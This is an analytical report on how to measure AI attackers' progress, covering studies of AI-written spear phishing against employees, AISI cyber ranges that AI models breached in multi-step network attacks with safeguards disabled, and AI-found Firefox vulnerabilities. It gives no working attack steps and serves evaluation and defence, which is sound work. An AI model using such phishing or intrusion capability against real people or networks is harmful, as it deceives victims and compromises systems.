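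That fifth part adjusts the rating for the defender's history. Suppose a fake invoice has 10 cues and scores 20 on the first four parts. If the staff have had no training, the fit is strong and the email counts as very difficult to detect. If they have since had training that subtracts 6 points, the score falls to 14 and the same email is only moderately difficult. This adjustment helps explain a click rate to management. But a tester comparing attackers should leave the fifth part out, because it would make an attacker look weaker when the staff had simply been trained.

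*Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well the scale predicts clicks. Each of 12,511 employees at a US financial technology company received one of nine test emails. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. A firm that switched from easy to hard emails could therefore see its click rate double without any change in its staff.

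The rating poorly predicts whether a particular person will click. Rozema and Davis report that difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation between individuals. This is less of a problem for a tester who wants to predict the click rate of a whole workforce, but nine emails are too few to establish how well the scale does that. One unusually tempting email could account for much of the difference between the categories, and adding more employees wouldn't fix this. Slides from NIST show click rates from 3.2% to 49.3%, a far wider range than that of these three averages.

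The scale may be least useful for comparing new AI attackers. *SoK* (2025), a research review, reports that AI-written phishing tends to have fewer obvious spelling and grammar mistakes. Spelling is only one of the 23 cues, but the guide counts every mistake separately, so clean writing can reduce the total considerably. An email with few cues gets the highest difficulty rating even if its story fits the recipients only moderately well, so two attackers could both reach that rating even though one fools far more people.

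### Newcomers who have already learned

Recruiting new participants only partly solves the problem, because people who have never taken part in a test still use chatbots at work and receive AI-written messages from strangers. Someone who joins a study this year may therefore respond differently from someone who joined two years ago.

A tester who wants to know whether attackers have improved needs this year's newcomers to be like the earlier ones, and random selection can't ensure that if the population has changed. For most surveys, such change is a reason to recruit new people. The German health panel plans to add a refreshment sample every two years because births, deaths and migration change the population, and its researchers want to describe the population as it is now.

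It is unclear whether the public is becoming more or less wary of AI. People may learn to recognize the style of AI writing, as quiz takers may have done with Claude's repetitive phrasing. They may also come to rely on AI, since users of the chatbot in the eight-week persuasion experiment trusted it more after a month of ordinary use. People could even become warier of emails from strangers while becoming less wary of their own AI assistant.

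The fifth group in the Solomon example offers a way to measure this drift. The tester keeps the old attacker as a benchmark and tries it on a fresh sample of people every year. If its success rate falls from 20% to 15%, the public has become more resistant to that attacker, though perhaps only because its emails have become dated or people have learned to spot its particular style.

A more direct method is a Solomon design in which the treatment is everyday AI use. The researcher would give an AI assistant to a random half of a group of non-users for several months, then test everyone with the same attacker. This would show how using an assistant affects people's resistance, apart from the effect of any earlier test. The method gets harder to use every year, because the people who still don't use AI are increasingly unlike everyone else, and even they hear about it from friends and the news.

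## Records of simulated phishing at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails every month or quarter, so they have longer records of people facing repeated attacks than most laboratories do. People wrote most of these emails, but how staff change over repeated tests matters just as much when the attacker is an AI system.

### Three large studies of staff

*Phishing in Organizations* describes an experiment that Daniele Lain and two colleagues ran with a company of more than 56,000 employees. Of these, 14,733 each received eight simulated phishing emails between July 2019 and October 2020, in a mostly random order. Recipients clicked on 5.7% of the emails, and 32% of recipients clicked at least once.

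The share of staff who had clicked at least once, 32%, is a running total that can only rise, so it doesn't show whether staff were becoming more careful. It does show that some people click more than others, because if everyone had had a 5.7% chance of clicking on each email, about 37% would have clicked at least once. Part of the gap between 37% and 32% comes from warning banners, which the company put on test emails to two-thirds of the staff. Those employees clicked on about 3.5% of the emails, compared with 10% for the rest. Allowing for the banners reduces the expected share from 37% to 35%, still higher than the actual 32%.

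Half of the staff saw a training page after clicking, which they could ignore. They clicked more often than the other half, 3,593 times against 3,087, or on about 6.1% of emails against 5.2%. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense of security. In a later survey, which only 151 employees completed, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

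*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a large improvement among just over 1,300 employees of 20 companies with the same European owner, followed through 2024. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The test emails' success rate dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last three months. The drop from 8.5% to 4.2% is a fairer measure of the change over the year, because most of the staff take their vacation in July and August, and people who are away don't click.

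The third study, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), is a randomized trial at University of California San Diego Health. It covers eight monthly simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Four randomly chosen groups saw different kinds of training page after a click, while a control group saw only an error message. The click rate in the trained groups was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. By the end, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

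### Why the studies disagree

Dawkins and Haney write in *Beyond the Click* that whether this kind of training works is still "a hotly-debated topic". Some of the disagreement arises because the three studies made different comparisons.

| Study | After a click | Compared with | Difference in click or success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | Optional training page | Similar staff with no training page | 0.9 points higher |
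| Tóth and colleagues | Mandatory course | The same companies in January | 4.3 points lower |
| Ho and colleagues | Optional training page | Similar staff with an error page | 1.7 points lower |

Only the first and third studies isolate the effect of training. The 4.3-point drop also includes the effects of anything else that changed during 2024, such as which emails the staff received. Tóth and colleagues used 31 emails, with success rates from 0% to 36%. In the San Diego trial, an email about resetting a password fooled 1.8% of recipients and one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%, so changing the emails alone could produce a 4.3-point drop.

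The two randomized experiments, however, measure only part of the adaptation. Their control groups received the same test emails as everyone else, so any caution people learned from the emails themselves would lower the click rate in every group and would not show up in the comparison between groups. A training page can therefore have almost no effect even though the tests make staff warier. Measuring the effect of the tests would require a group that did not receive them, as in the Solomon design.

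Mandatory training may also work better than optional training. In San Diego, more than half of the visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. Volunteers in earlier laboratory studies often spent several minutes on the material, which may be why those studies found larger benefits. San Diego also required all staff to take a yearly security course, but people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it many months before.

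As further evidence for their course, Tóth and colleagues report that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another. But most people would not have fallen for another anyway. The overall success rate was 5.1%, and someone who had six emails left and a 5.1% chance of falling for each would avoid all six 73% of the time without learning anything.

Their data on new employees are more informative. When new hires made up less than 10% of the workforce, they accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks, so they were at least three times as likely to be fooled as their colleagues. If established staff fall for 4% of emails and new hires for 12%, increasing new hires from none of the workforce to a tenth of it raises the overall rate from 4% to 4.8%. Established staff may do better because of the training, or because they know what the company's real emails look like.

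### Do people who click learn from it?

People who have clicked on a simulated phishing email are more likely to click on another. This could happen simply because some people were careless from the start, so the lists of repeat clickers that employers often keep don't show that clicking becomes a habit or that the training has failed.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a large research university to try to separate these explanations. The university ran 17 phishing campaigns on its faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. The records cover 19,341 people and 192,840 emails, about ten per person. Anyone who clicked went straight to a training page. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't clicked.

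This gap can appear even if no one learns anything or forms a habit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 employees always have a 40% chance of clicking, and the other 900 always have a 7% chance. In the first round, 40 of the 100 click and 63 of the 900. In the second round, about 20 of these 103 people (20%) click again, and about 83 of the 897 who didn't click in the first round (9%) click. These rates are almost exactly the university's figures.

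The university's staff may still have changed their behavior, because learning and stable differences between employees can produce the same two percentages. Hydari and colleagues used each employee's longer history to distinguish the two explanations. They estimated how much clicking on one email and then getting the training page changed an employee's chance of clicking on the next email. The table shows their results with different corrections.

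| Method | Effect of a click on the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Comparing each employee with their own average | −8.8 points |
| No correction for individual differences or history | +11.6 points |
| Correcting for recent history | +9.8 points |
| Correcting for stable differences | +1.4 points |
| Correcting for both | +7.1 points |

### How the corrections work

The first method compares each person only with themselves, to remove stable differences such as carelessness. Because each person has only a few observations, the method produces a statistical artifact, known as Nickell bias, that makes clicking appear to teach people to be more careful.

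If an employee clicked on two of ten emails, in random order, a click on the third email leaves one click among the other nine, so the chance of a click on the fourth is 1 in 9, or 11%. Without a click on the third, the other nine include both clicks, and the chance is 2 in 9, or 22%. Clicking therefore seems to reduce the next click rate by 11 points, although the order was random. With about ten emails per person, this artifact alone is large enough to produce a result like −8.8.

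The correction for recent history deals with the fact that the university didn't choose at random who saw the training page. People's earlier clicks and reports, and the time since their last test, affect both whether they click now and whether they click next time. Hydari and colleagues gave each observation a weight, which multiplies together one fraction for each email so far:

probability of what the employee did, given their background / probability of what the employee did, given their background and history

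Background includes things like job type and department. Suppose an employee has a 12% chance of clicking based on their background, but a 30% chance based on their history. If they click, the click is weighted by 12/30, or 0.4. If another employee has the same background but only an 8% chance based on their history, their click is weighted by 12/8, or 1.5. After weighting, employees who clicked have similar histories to those who didn't, much as they would if chance had decided who clicked. This works only if the records include everything that matters. For example, someone who clicked because of an unusually busy month may still be busy when the next email arrives, and the records may not show it.

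The correction for stable differences estimates how click-prone each person was to begin with. The estimate is based on whether they clicked on the first email in their record, how many emails they received, their department and job status, and the kinds of email and training page they saw. It also allows for a constant personal tendency to click that these facts don't explain. With this correction, the effect of a click falls to 1.4 points.

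Combining the two corrections should give the best answer, but standard software couldn't apply the weights to a model with that extra personal tendency, so the combined version relies only on the recorded facts about each person. If two people have the same records but one is more careless, the estimate will include some of that carelessness as an effect of clicking. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 7.1 points as a plausible upper limit and 1.4 as a conservative lower limit.

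They conclude that roughly 85–90% of the apparent effect of clicking may reflect stable differences between people. That figure depends on the lower limit, since a drop from 11.6 points to 1.4 removes 88% of the effect, while a drop to 7.1 removes only 39%. Stable differences probably explain most of the repeat clicking, but the click itself could still have a substantial effect.

Either way, people became more likely to click again after clicking and seeing a training page. This doesn't contradict the San Diego trial, where training reduced clicking slightly. Ho and colleagues compared people who saw different pages after a click, while Hydari and colleagues compared people who clicked with people who didn't.

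Clicking on one simulated phishing email has a small effect on a whole workforce's later click rate. About 12.5% of the university's emails got a click. If clicking makes those people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time, the overall click rate in the next round rises by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The choice of email can easily change the rate by ten times as much.

### Learning that depends on the email

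The effect of a click also depended on how similar the next email was. Hydari and colleagues recorded which of five cues each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity, or references to the university. They measured the similarity of two emails by dividing the number of cues they shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, an email that uses authority and urgency shares one of three cues with an email that uses urgency and curiosity, so their similarity is 0.33.

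Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points when the two had no cues in common, and by 11.1 points when they had exactly the same cues. These figures come from the combined method, so they may be too high, but the difference between them suggests that people change in ways specific to the kind of email they have seen. A tester who sends several similar emails in a row may therefore get a different result from one who varies them.

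The effect of a click on later clicks also depended on the training page. A click raised the next click rate by 6.2 points when the page had none of the design features that Hydari and colleagues recorded. The increase was only 0.1 points when the page discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and urged people to report such emails. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than people who left within 10 seconds. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page with no penalty may teach people that clicking is safe.

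The evidence about page design is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The university did not randomly assign the pages, and each campaign had its own email and page, so there were only 17 combinations. Pages about emotions appeared only after emails that appealed to curiosity, so it is hard to tell whether the page or the email caused the difference.

### Hoxhunt's comparison of AI and human emails

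Hoxhunt's tests on its own trained users are the best-known comparison over time of AI and human phishing attacks on real employees. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked.

| | 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 | Change from 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI emails | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% | −4% |
| Human red-team emails | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% | −46% |
| AI rate divided by human rate | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.24 | +79% |

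AI emails were less effective than human emails in 2023 but more effective in March 2025, because the human success rate fell by almost half. The AI success rate also fell slightly. If human emails had still succeeded 4.2% of the time in March 2025, the ratio of AI to human success rates would have been 0.66, a little lower than in 2023.

AI may still have improved a lot, because the staff may have become much harder to fool. Hoxhunt's comparison uses the human red team as a benchmark to show how much the staff's resistance had changed.

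In log-odds, the human success rate fell by 0.64 and the AI rate by 0.04. If the human team's skill stayed the same and the staff's resistance to both kinds of email rose by the same amount, that amount was 0.64, and the AI attacker's strength rose by 0.60. The table gives the changes in log-odds under this explanation and four others that fit the 2023 and 2025 results equally well.

| What happened | Human team's skill | Resistance to human emails | Resistance to AI emails | AI attacker's strength |
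|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff became equally wary of both | 0 | +0.64 | +0.64 | +0.60 |
| The human team also improved | +0.30 | +0.94 | +0.94 | +0.90 |
| The human team got worse | −0.64 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Staff became wary only of human emails | 0 | +0.64 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Staff became warier of AI emails | 0 | +0.64 | +0.94 | +0.90 |

The AI attacker could therefore have improved by 0.60, by much more, or not at all. Hoxhunt's claim that the AI improved needs some evidence that the human team didn't get worse and that the staff didn't become wary mainly of the human team's emails.

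Staff may not have become equally resistant to AI and human emails. The university records suggest that people respond differently to different kinds of email. Hoxhunt found in 2023 that its training protected people especially well against AI emails. In 2024, its AI agent did better than humans against novices, while human emails were much more effective against people with over six months of training. If that pattern continued, the simple calculation underestimates the AI's improvement. But Hoxhunt changed how its AI wrote emails, so what staff had learned about the old ones may not have helped them with the new ones.

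The human emails may have changed as well. Hoxhunt describes its AI agent as replacing the usual libraries of attacks, so some of the human emails may have been older or written for a broad audience. If those emails had leaked or become dated, the human success rate would have fallen even if the red team's skill and the staff's general caution stayed the same.

### What the advertised 55% adds up

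Hoxhunt advertises the results as a 55% improvement in AI's performance relative to human red teams. The AI success rate was 31% below the human rate in 2023 and 24% above it in March 2025, a difference of 55 percentage points.

The 55% improvement is the difference in percentage points between two comparisons that use different human success rates as their base. It doesn't mean that AI emails fooled 55% more people. If the AI rate had stayed at 2.9% while the human rate fell to 2.34%, the same calculation would still have given an improvement of 55%.

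Hoxhunt also reports a 142% decline in human performance relative to AI, calculated differently from the same results. Human emails were 44.8% more effective than AI emails in 2023 and 19% less effective in 2025, a difference of 64 points, which Hoxhunt divided by the original 44.8 to get 142%. The method it used for AI would give a human decline of 64%, and the method it used for humans would give an AI improvement of 177%. The ratio of the AI success rate to the human success rate is easier to interpret, and it rose by 79%.

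Some readers probably took the 55% as a measure of AI's own progress. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*, for example, said in its opening summary that AI had made spear phishing, which targets particular people, 55% more effective since 2023. The article explains the comparison with humans further down but doesn't mention that the AI success rate had fallen.

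### Changes in Hoxhunt's method

Hoxhunt's switch from single prompts to an AI agent also changed what information the AI received. In 2023, ChatGPT and the human red team started from the same prompt, but the later agent was given information about each recipient, such as their role and country. The newer results therefore reflect better information and instructions as well as any improvement in the underlying model. Hoxhunt acknowledges that the 2023 and 2025 failure rates don't compare well because of this change, and says that the relative performance is more informative. But relative performance is calculated from the same failure rates, so the change in method affects it too.

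The agent wrote some emails from scratch and improved others that people had written. Hoxhunt combines both kinds in one AI success rate, which therefore includes some of the human team's skill. An AI system might beat the human team in this test by improving good human emails, even if it couldn't write a convincing one by itself.

Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells training that it says protects people from AI attacks and offers the AI agent from the experiment as part of its product. Its report presents evidence that AI attacks are getting stronger and that Hoxhunt's users are getting safer, and both findings are good for its business. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but an independent tester would probably have given more attention to the falling human success rate.

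Osterman Research disagrees with Hoxhunt that the absolute rates matter less. It takes the results for human-written phishing as a sign that people had become almost twice as good at spotting it. It also notes that the AI success rate never exceeded its 2023 level, and that another test six months later would show whether AI was pulling ahead. Osterman Research wanted the same emails sent to people who had taken conventional security training. Comparing the two groups could show how much the results depend on Hoxhunt's training, though the conventionally trained group would have learned from tests of their own.

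Osterman Research notes that many people now use AI to write legitimate emails. Phishing emails may become harder to spot if all email becomes equally polished, or easier if people learn to associate polished writing with AI.

### The stronger part of the Hoxhunt evidence

The results from November 2024 to March 2025 are better evidence that the AI improved than the full series is. Hoxhunt used its AI agent on both dates, and the human success rate barely changed, from 2.3% to 2.25%. The AI success rate rose by about a third, from 2.1% to 2.78%. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI emails on each date, so the increase is much too large to be chance. The agent also caught up with or overtook the human team among users of every skill level, so a change in the mix of novices and experienced users can't explain the whole result.

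Hoxhunt's agent therefore probably improved over those few months. The results don't show whether the improvement came from a better AI model, better instructions or a higher share of emails based on human work. They are also weak evidence about the much longer period from 2023 to 2024, when the method changed and both success rates fell.

Hoxhunt's view that relative performance is more informative also has some outside support. SecurityWeek reports that in a similar test IBM ran in 2023, 11% of people clicked on an AI email and 14% on a human one. Both rates were more than three times as high as Hoxhunt's that year, but the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate was 0.79, fairly close to Hoxhunt's 0.69. This is only one pair of tests, but it suggests that the ratio may carry over between workforces better than the rates do.

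Hoxhunt could test its assumptions by sending saved human and AI emails from 2023, along with new ones, to staff at companies that have just signed up, before their first training session. If it assigned the emails at random, comparing the old and new human emails would show whether the red team's work had weakened. Repeating the test on staff with a year of training would show whether the training protects equally well against human and AI emails. Some of the old emails might be dated, but that would matter less when comparing new and experienced staff in the same month.

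### AI and human emails in a single round

Testers who only want to know whether AI or human emails currently work better can avoid most of these problems by sending both at the same time to similar people. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 7,700 people at a university. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, with little difference between those written by people and by AI. The rate was 10.0% for emails that AI had tailored to each recipient and 24.2% for emails that people had tailored.

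The AI-to-human ratio for tailored emails was therefore 0.41, far below Hoxhunt's 1.24 a year or more earlier. This doesn't mean that AI got worse. Czybik and colleagues ran freely available AI models on their own computers and made no great effort to optimize them, so they describe their result as a lower limit. They also compared the AI with people who had written to each recipient individually, which few attackers could do for thousands of targets. The result of such a test depends heavily on how much time the humans get.

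Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* that fully automated AI emails had the same click rate as emails by human experts. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university mailing lists and flyers, and sent each person one of four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

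The tie is weak evidence that AI and experts are equally good, because each group had only about 25 people and the margin of error for the difference between them is about 28 percentage points in either direction. Heiding and colleagues chose the sample size to detect large effects, such as the gap between 12% and 54%, and it was large enough to do so.

The two attackers also had different tasks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, that the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The AI's individual emails therefore matched the performance of one good email aimed at a group of students and researchers. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, where the human attackers also tailored each email, the humans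 did more than twice as well as the AI.

The 54% click rate is about 19 times Hoxhunt's 2.78% for AI emails in March 2025. Most of this gap probably comes from the recipients and the setting, because the gap for human-written emails is even larger, at 54% against 2.25%. Heiding and colleagues' participants thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails, and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, so they had reason to expect a relevant message from a stranger. Hoxhunt's recipients were at work, and their employers were paying to train them to spot phishing emails.

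Tests on newly recruited people can also be hard to compare. In an earlier experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 112 participants, which Czybik and colleagues summarize, AI emails reached click rates of up to 44% and expert emails up to 79%. In the later experiment, both reached 54%. The AI rate rose by 10 points and the expert rate fell by 25, so the gap again narrowed mostly because the human-written emails did worse. Training can't explain that drop if the second group of participants was new. Differences in the emails, the people recruited or the way the researchers chose the highest rates could all have contributed, and the samples were small enough for chance to have had a large effect.

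## Tests on software and networks that are repaired between rounds

Unlike a workforce, a cyber range (a replica network) can stay the same from one test to the next, because the tester restores it from a saved copy before each attempt. Every attacker meets the same machines with the same weaknesses, so the range is a frozen defender until its builders replace it with a harder one. That may happen soon, because a range that the best AI systems always solve can no longer be used to rank them.

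### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

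Both models had ten attempts at the same network and the same limit on how much text they could process, so the six-step lead comes from differences between the models and from chance. The lead might change with a different limit, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached this one.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

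AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the December results for Zero Energy, the hardest so far. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The table combines these results with the run counts from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A dash marks a pairing that is not among these results.

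| Attacker | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | none | – |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Each column compares attackers on one unchanged target. The Zero Energy column is good evidence that both Astra models are stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol on this kind of network. It doesn't show which Astra model is stronger, because both always succeeded, and even 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate of about 76%. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, with a median solution that took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Time is the better measure of progress, because cost also depends on OpenAI's prices.

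Comparing across columns is much harder, because no model in the table has results on both The Last Ones and Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably stronger than the Mythos versions, because it always solved a range that AISI designed to be harder than one the Mythos versions often failed. This assumes that the range is harder for every attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy doesn't show that it is weaker than Mythos Preview, which might have failed there too. Running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would settle this, and AISI expects to test models from other companies.

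The apparent size of an improvement also depends on the range. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulated network attacks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The gap between the two models was therefore 6 percentage points on Irregular's tasks, compared with 100 points on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved nearly all of Irregular's tasks, so a newer model had little room to do better.

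### Test builders as adapting defenders

When a builder replaces a solved range, the defender has adapted, even though each range stays the same. AISI described the reason for replacing ranges in April, when it wrote that undefended test environments would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models or show trends. It has made its tests harder since 2023, moving from questions in a chat window to short hacking puzzles and then to whole networks.

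Suppose a builder releases a new range every year and always makes it hard enough that the current best model solves it 30% of the time. The published current-pair result will be 30% every year, however fast the models improve, because the builder's adjustments cancel the attackers' progress. The defender's learning had the same effect in the invented test that stayed at 40%.

In practice, builders can't judge the difficulty so precisely. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The models solved it the first time AISI tested them, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he and his colleagues had expected the range to last much longer. This suggests that the models improved faster than AISI had predicted, though AISI may also have overestimated how hard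 the range was.

A builder can replace a range and still measure progress by running a few older models on the new one. AISI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without that result, nobody could tell whether the Astra models had reached a new level of capability or Zero Energy was easy.

### Conditions of the Zero Energy test

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits AISI attached to its results. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results describe the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attacks. AISI also turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no real users, cloud services or outdated systems.

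A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which AISI had not intended. The absolute success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how the models would perform on the network AISI meant to build. The mistake matters less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and still failed, but it could matter if only the stronger models were able to notice and use it.

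Repairing the router would create a new range, even if AISI kept the name. If the next model then solved the range in 8 of 12 runs, it might be weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, or the network might be harder. AISI could keep the flawed version for comparisons over time and use the repaired one to estimate the risk to real companies.

### Adding an active defender

A range with a security team that watches the network and responds would test skills that a range without defenders doesn't. In April, AISI noted that its ranges had no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so a fast, noisy attacker could do as well as a careful one. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model's advantage may be smaller when someone is watching the network. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

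But an active defender makes it harder to compare attackers. Suppose a human team faces ten attacks by an old model and then ten by a new one. The team will have practiced on the first ten attacks before it faces the new model, so the results will understate the new model's improvement. Alternating the two models would spread the practice more evenly. Using an AI defender and erasing its memory after every run, as in the experiments between AI models, would remove the problem. The tester would also have to keep the same defender even when a better one came out, because results against an upgraded defender couldn't be fairly compared with earlier ones.

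It is probably best to run every attacker on the same network with and without a defender. Results from the undefended network would be comparable over many years. Adding the defender would show how much of an attacker's gain remains after a response, at least from that particular defender. As of April, AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

### Counting flaws in code that is being repaired

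Software companies also use AI to search their own code for security flaws, which they then fix. The AI acts as the attacker, and the natural measure of its skill is the number of flaws it finds. But unlike a range, the code changes after every search.

The browser Firefox has been through several such rounds. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files. Anthropic sent Firefox's maker, Mozilla, 112 reports, which covered 22 security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox 150, released in April, then fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of them high-severity. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities,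 OpenAI Says* (2026) covers a later round with an OpenAI model.

Mythos Preview's count is 12 times that of Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Cyber's is less than a third of Mythos Preview's, but these ratios don't show how much the models differ in skill.

Mozilla credits the rise from 22 to 271 to both more capable models and its own better techniques for running them. After the first round, it built a system that searches many files in parallel and discards any suspected flaw that it cannot reproduce. Even with Opus 4.6, this system found many more unknown flaws, so the original 22 understates what that model could do. But Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found before Mythos Preview searched the code, which should have lowered Mythos Preview's count. The roughly twelvefold increase is therefore good evidence that the model and search system together improved a lot, but it does not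 measure how much the model alone improved.

The lower count for GPT-6 Cyber could be due to **depletion**, in which early searches remove the flaws that are easiest to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones. An AI system that finds 80% of the easy flaws and 2% of the hard ones will find 98. The owner fixes these, and a better system that finds 90% and 4% then searches the repaired program. It finds about 53 flaws, but would have found 126 in the original program. The old system would have found about 34 in the repaired program. A fair comparison uses the same version of the program for both systems, either 53 against 34 on the repaired version or 126 against 98 on the original.

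The example assumes that the flaws the first system missed are no harder for the second system to find than other flaws of the same kind. Similar AI systems probably miss many of the same flaws, and if they do, the second count would be even lower.

New code, by contrast, raises the number of flaws found. If the owner adds features with 40 new easy flaws between the two searches, the second system finds 36 of them and its total rises to about 89. Mozilla plans to have AI scan each change to Firefox as it comes in. Once most of the old flaws are gone, the number found this way will depend largely on how much code programmers write and how many mistakes they make.

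The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, has called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can finally find them all. That would require Mozilla to fix flaws faster than it adds them. Firefox had many old flaws, since the April fixes included mistakes that had been in the code for 15 and 20 years. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81, which is consistent with that, though some may have been in newer code.

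### Rediscovered flaws and changing ways of counting

Two searches may find the same flaw, and Mozilla checks for such duplicates. If it counts only new findings, an AI system gets no credit for finding a flaw that an earlier search reported but nobody has fixed yet, which makes the later system look weaker. A tester who wants to compare the two searches should therefore record everything each one finds.

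Rediscovery can also help estimate how many flaws remain, if two systems search the same version separately before anyone fixes anything. Suppose one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second system found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the program, its 80 imply a total of 200, and the two searches together have missed 60. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. The estimate is too low when both systems tend to find the same easy flaws, which seems likely with AI models.

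A change in how a company counts flaws can affect the total more than a change in the attacker. Each entry in the public catalog of known flaws has a CVE number, but Mozilla used to group many internally discovered flaws under one number. In Firefox 150, three CVE numbers covered 316 flaws, a total that differs from the 271 credited to Mythos Preview because it includes some that Mozilla found by other means. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each internally discovered flaw. Under the new rule, the three entries could have become 316 with no change in the code or the attacker. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

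The number of flaws a company fixes also depends on how much work it puts into repairs. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla found roughly 37 with techniques that don't use this AI system, such as feeding the browser random input. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. According to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), security repairs now take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering work, up from about 10% a year earlier. If repairs fall behind, a monthly count of fixes will measure how fast engineers repair flaws rather than how fast the AI finds them.

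Flaw counts also leave out the attacks that earlier repairs prevented. Mozilla had once changed Firefox's design to rule out a whole class of attack instead of fixing each case. Its logs record many failed attempts by the AI at this class of attack. A tester with such logs could learn something about the defender's resistance that isn't in the list of successful attacks.

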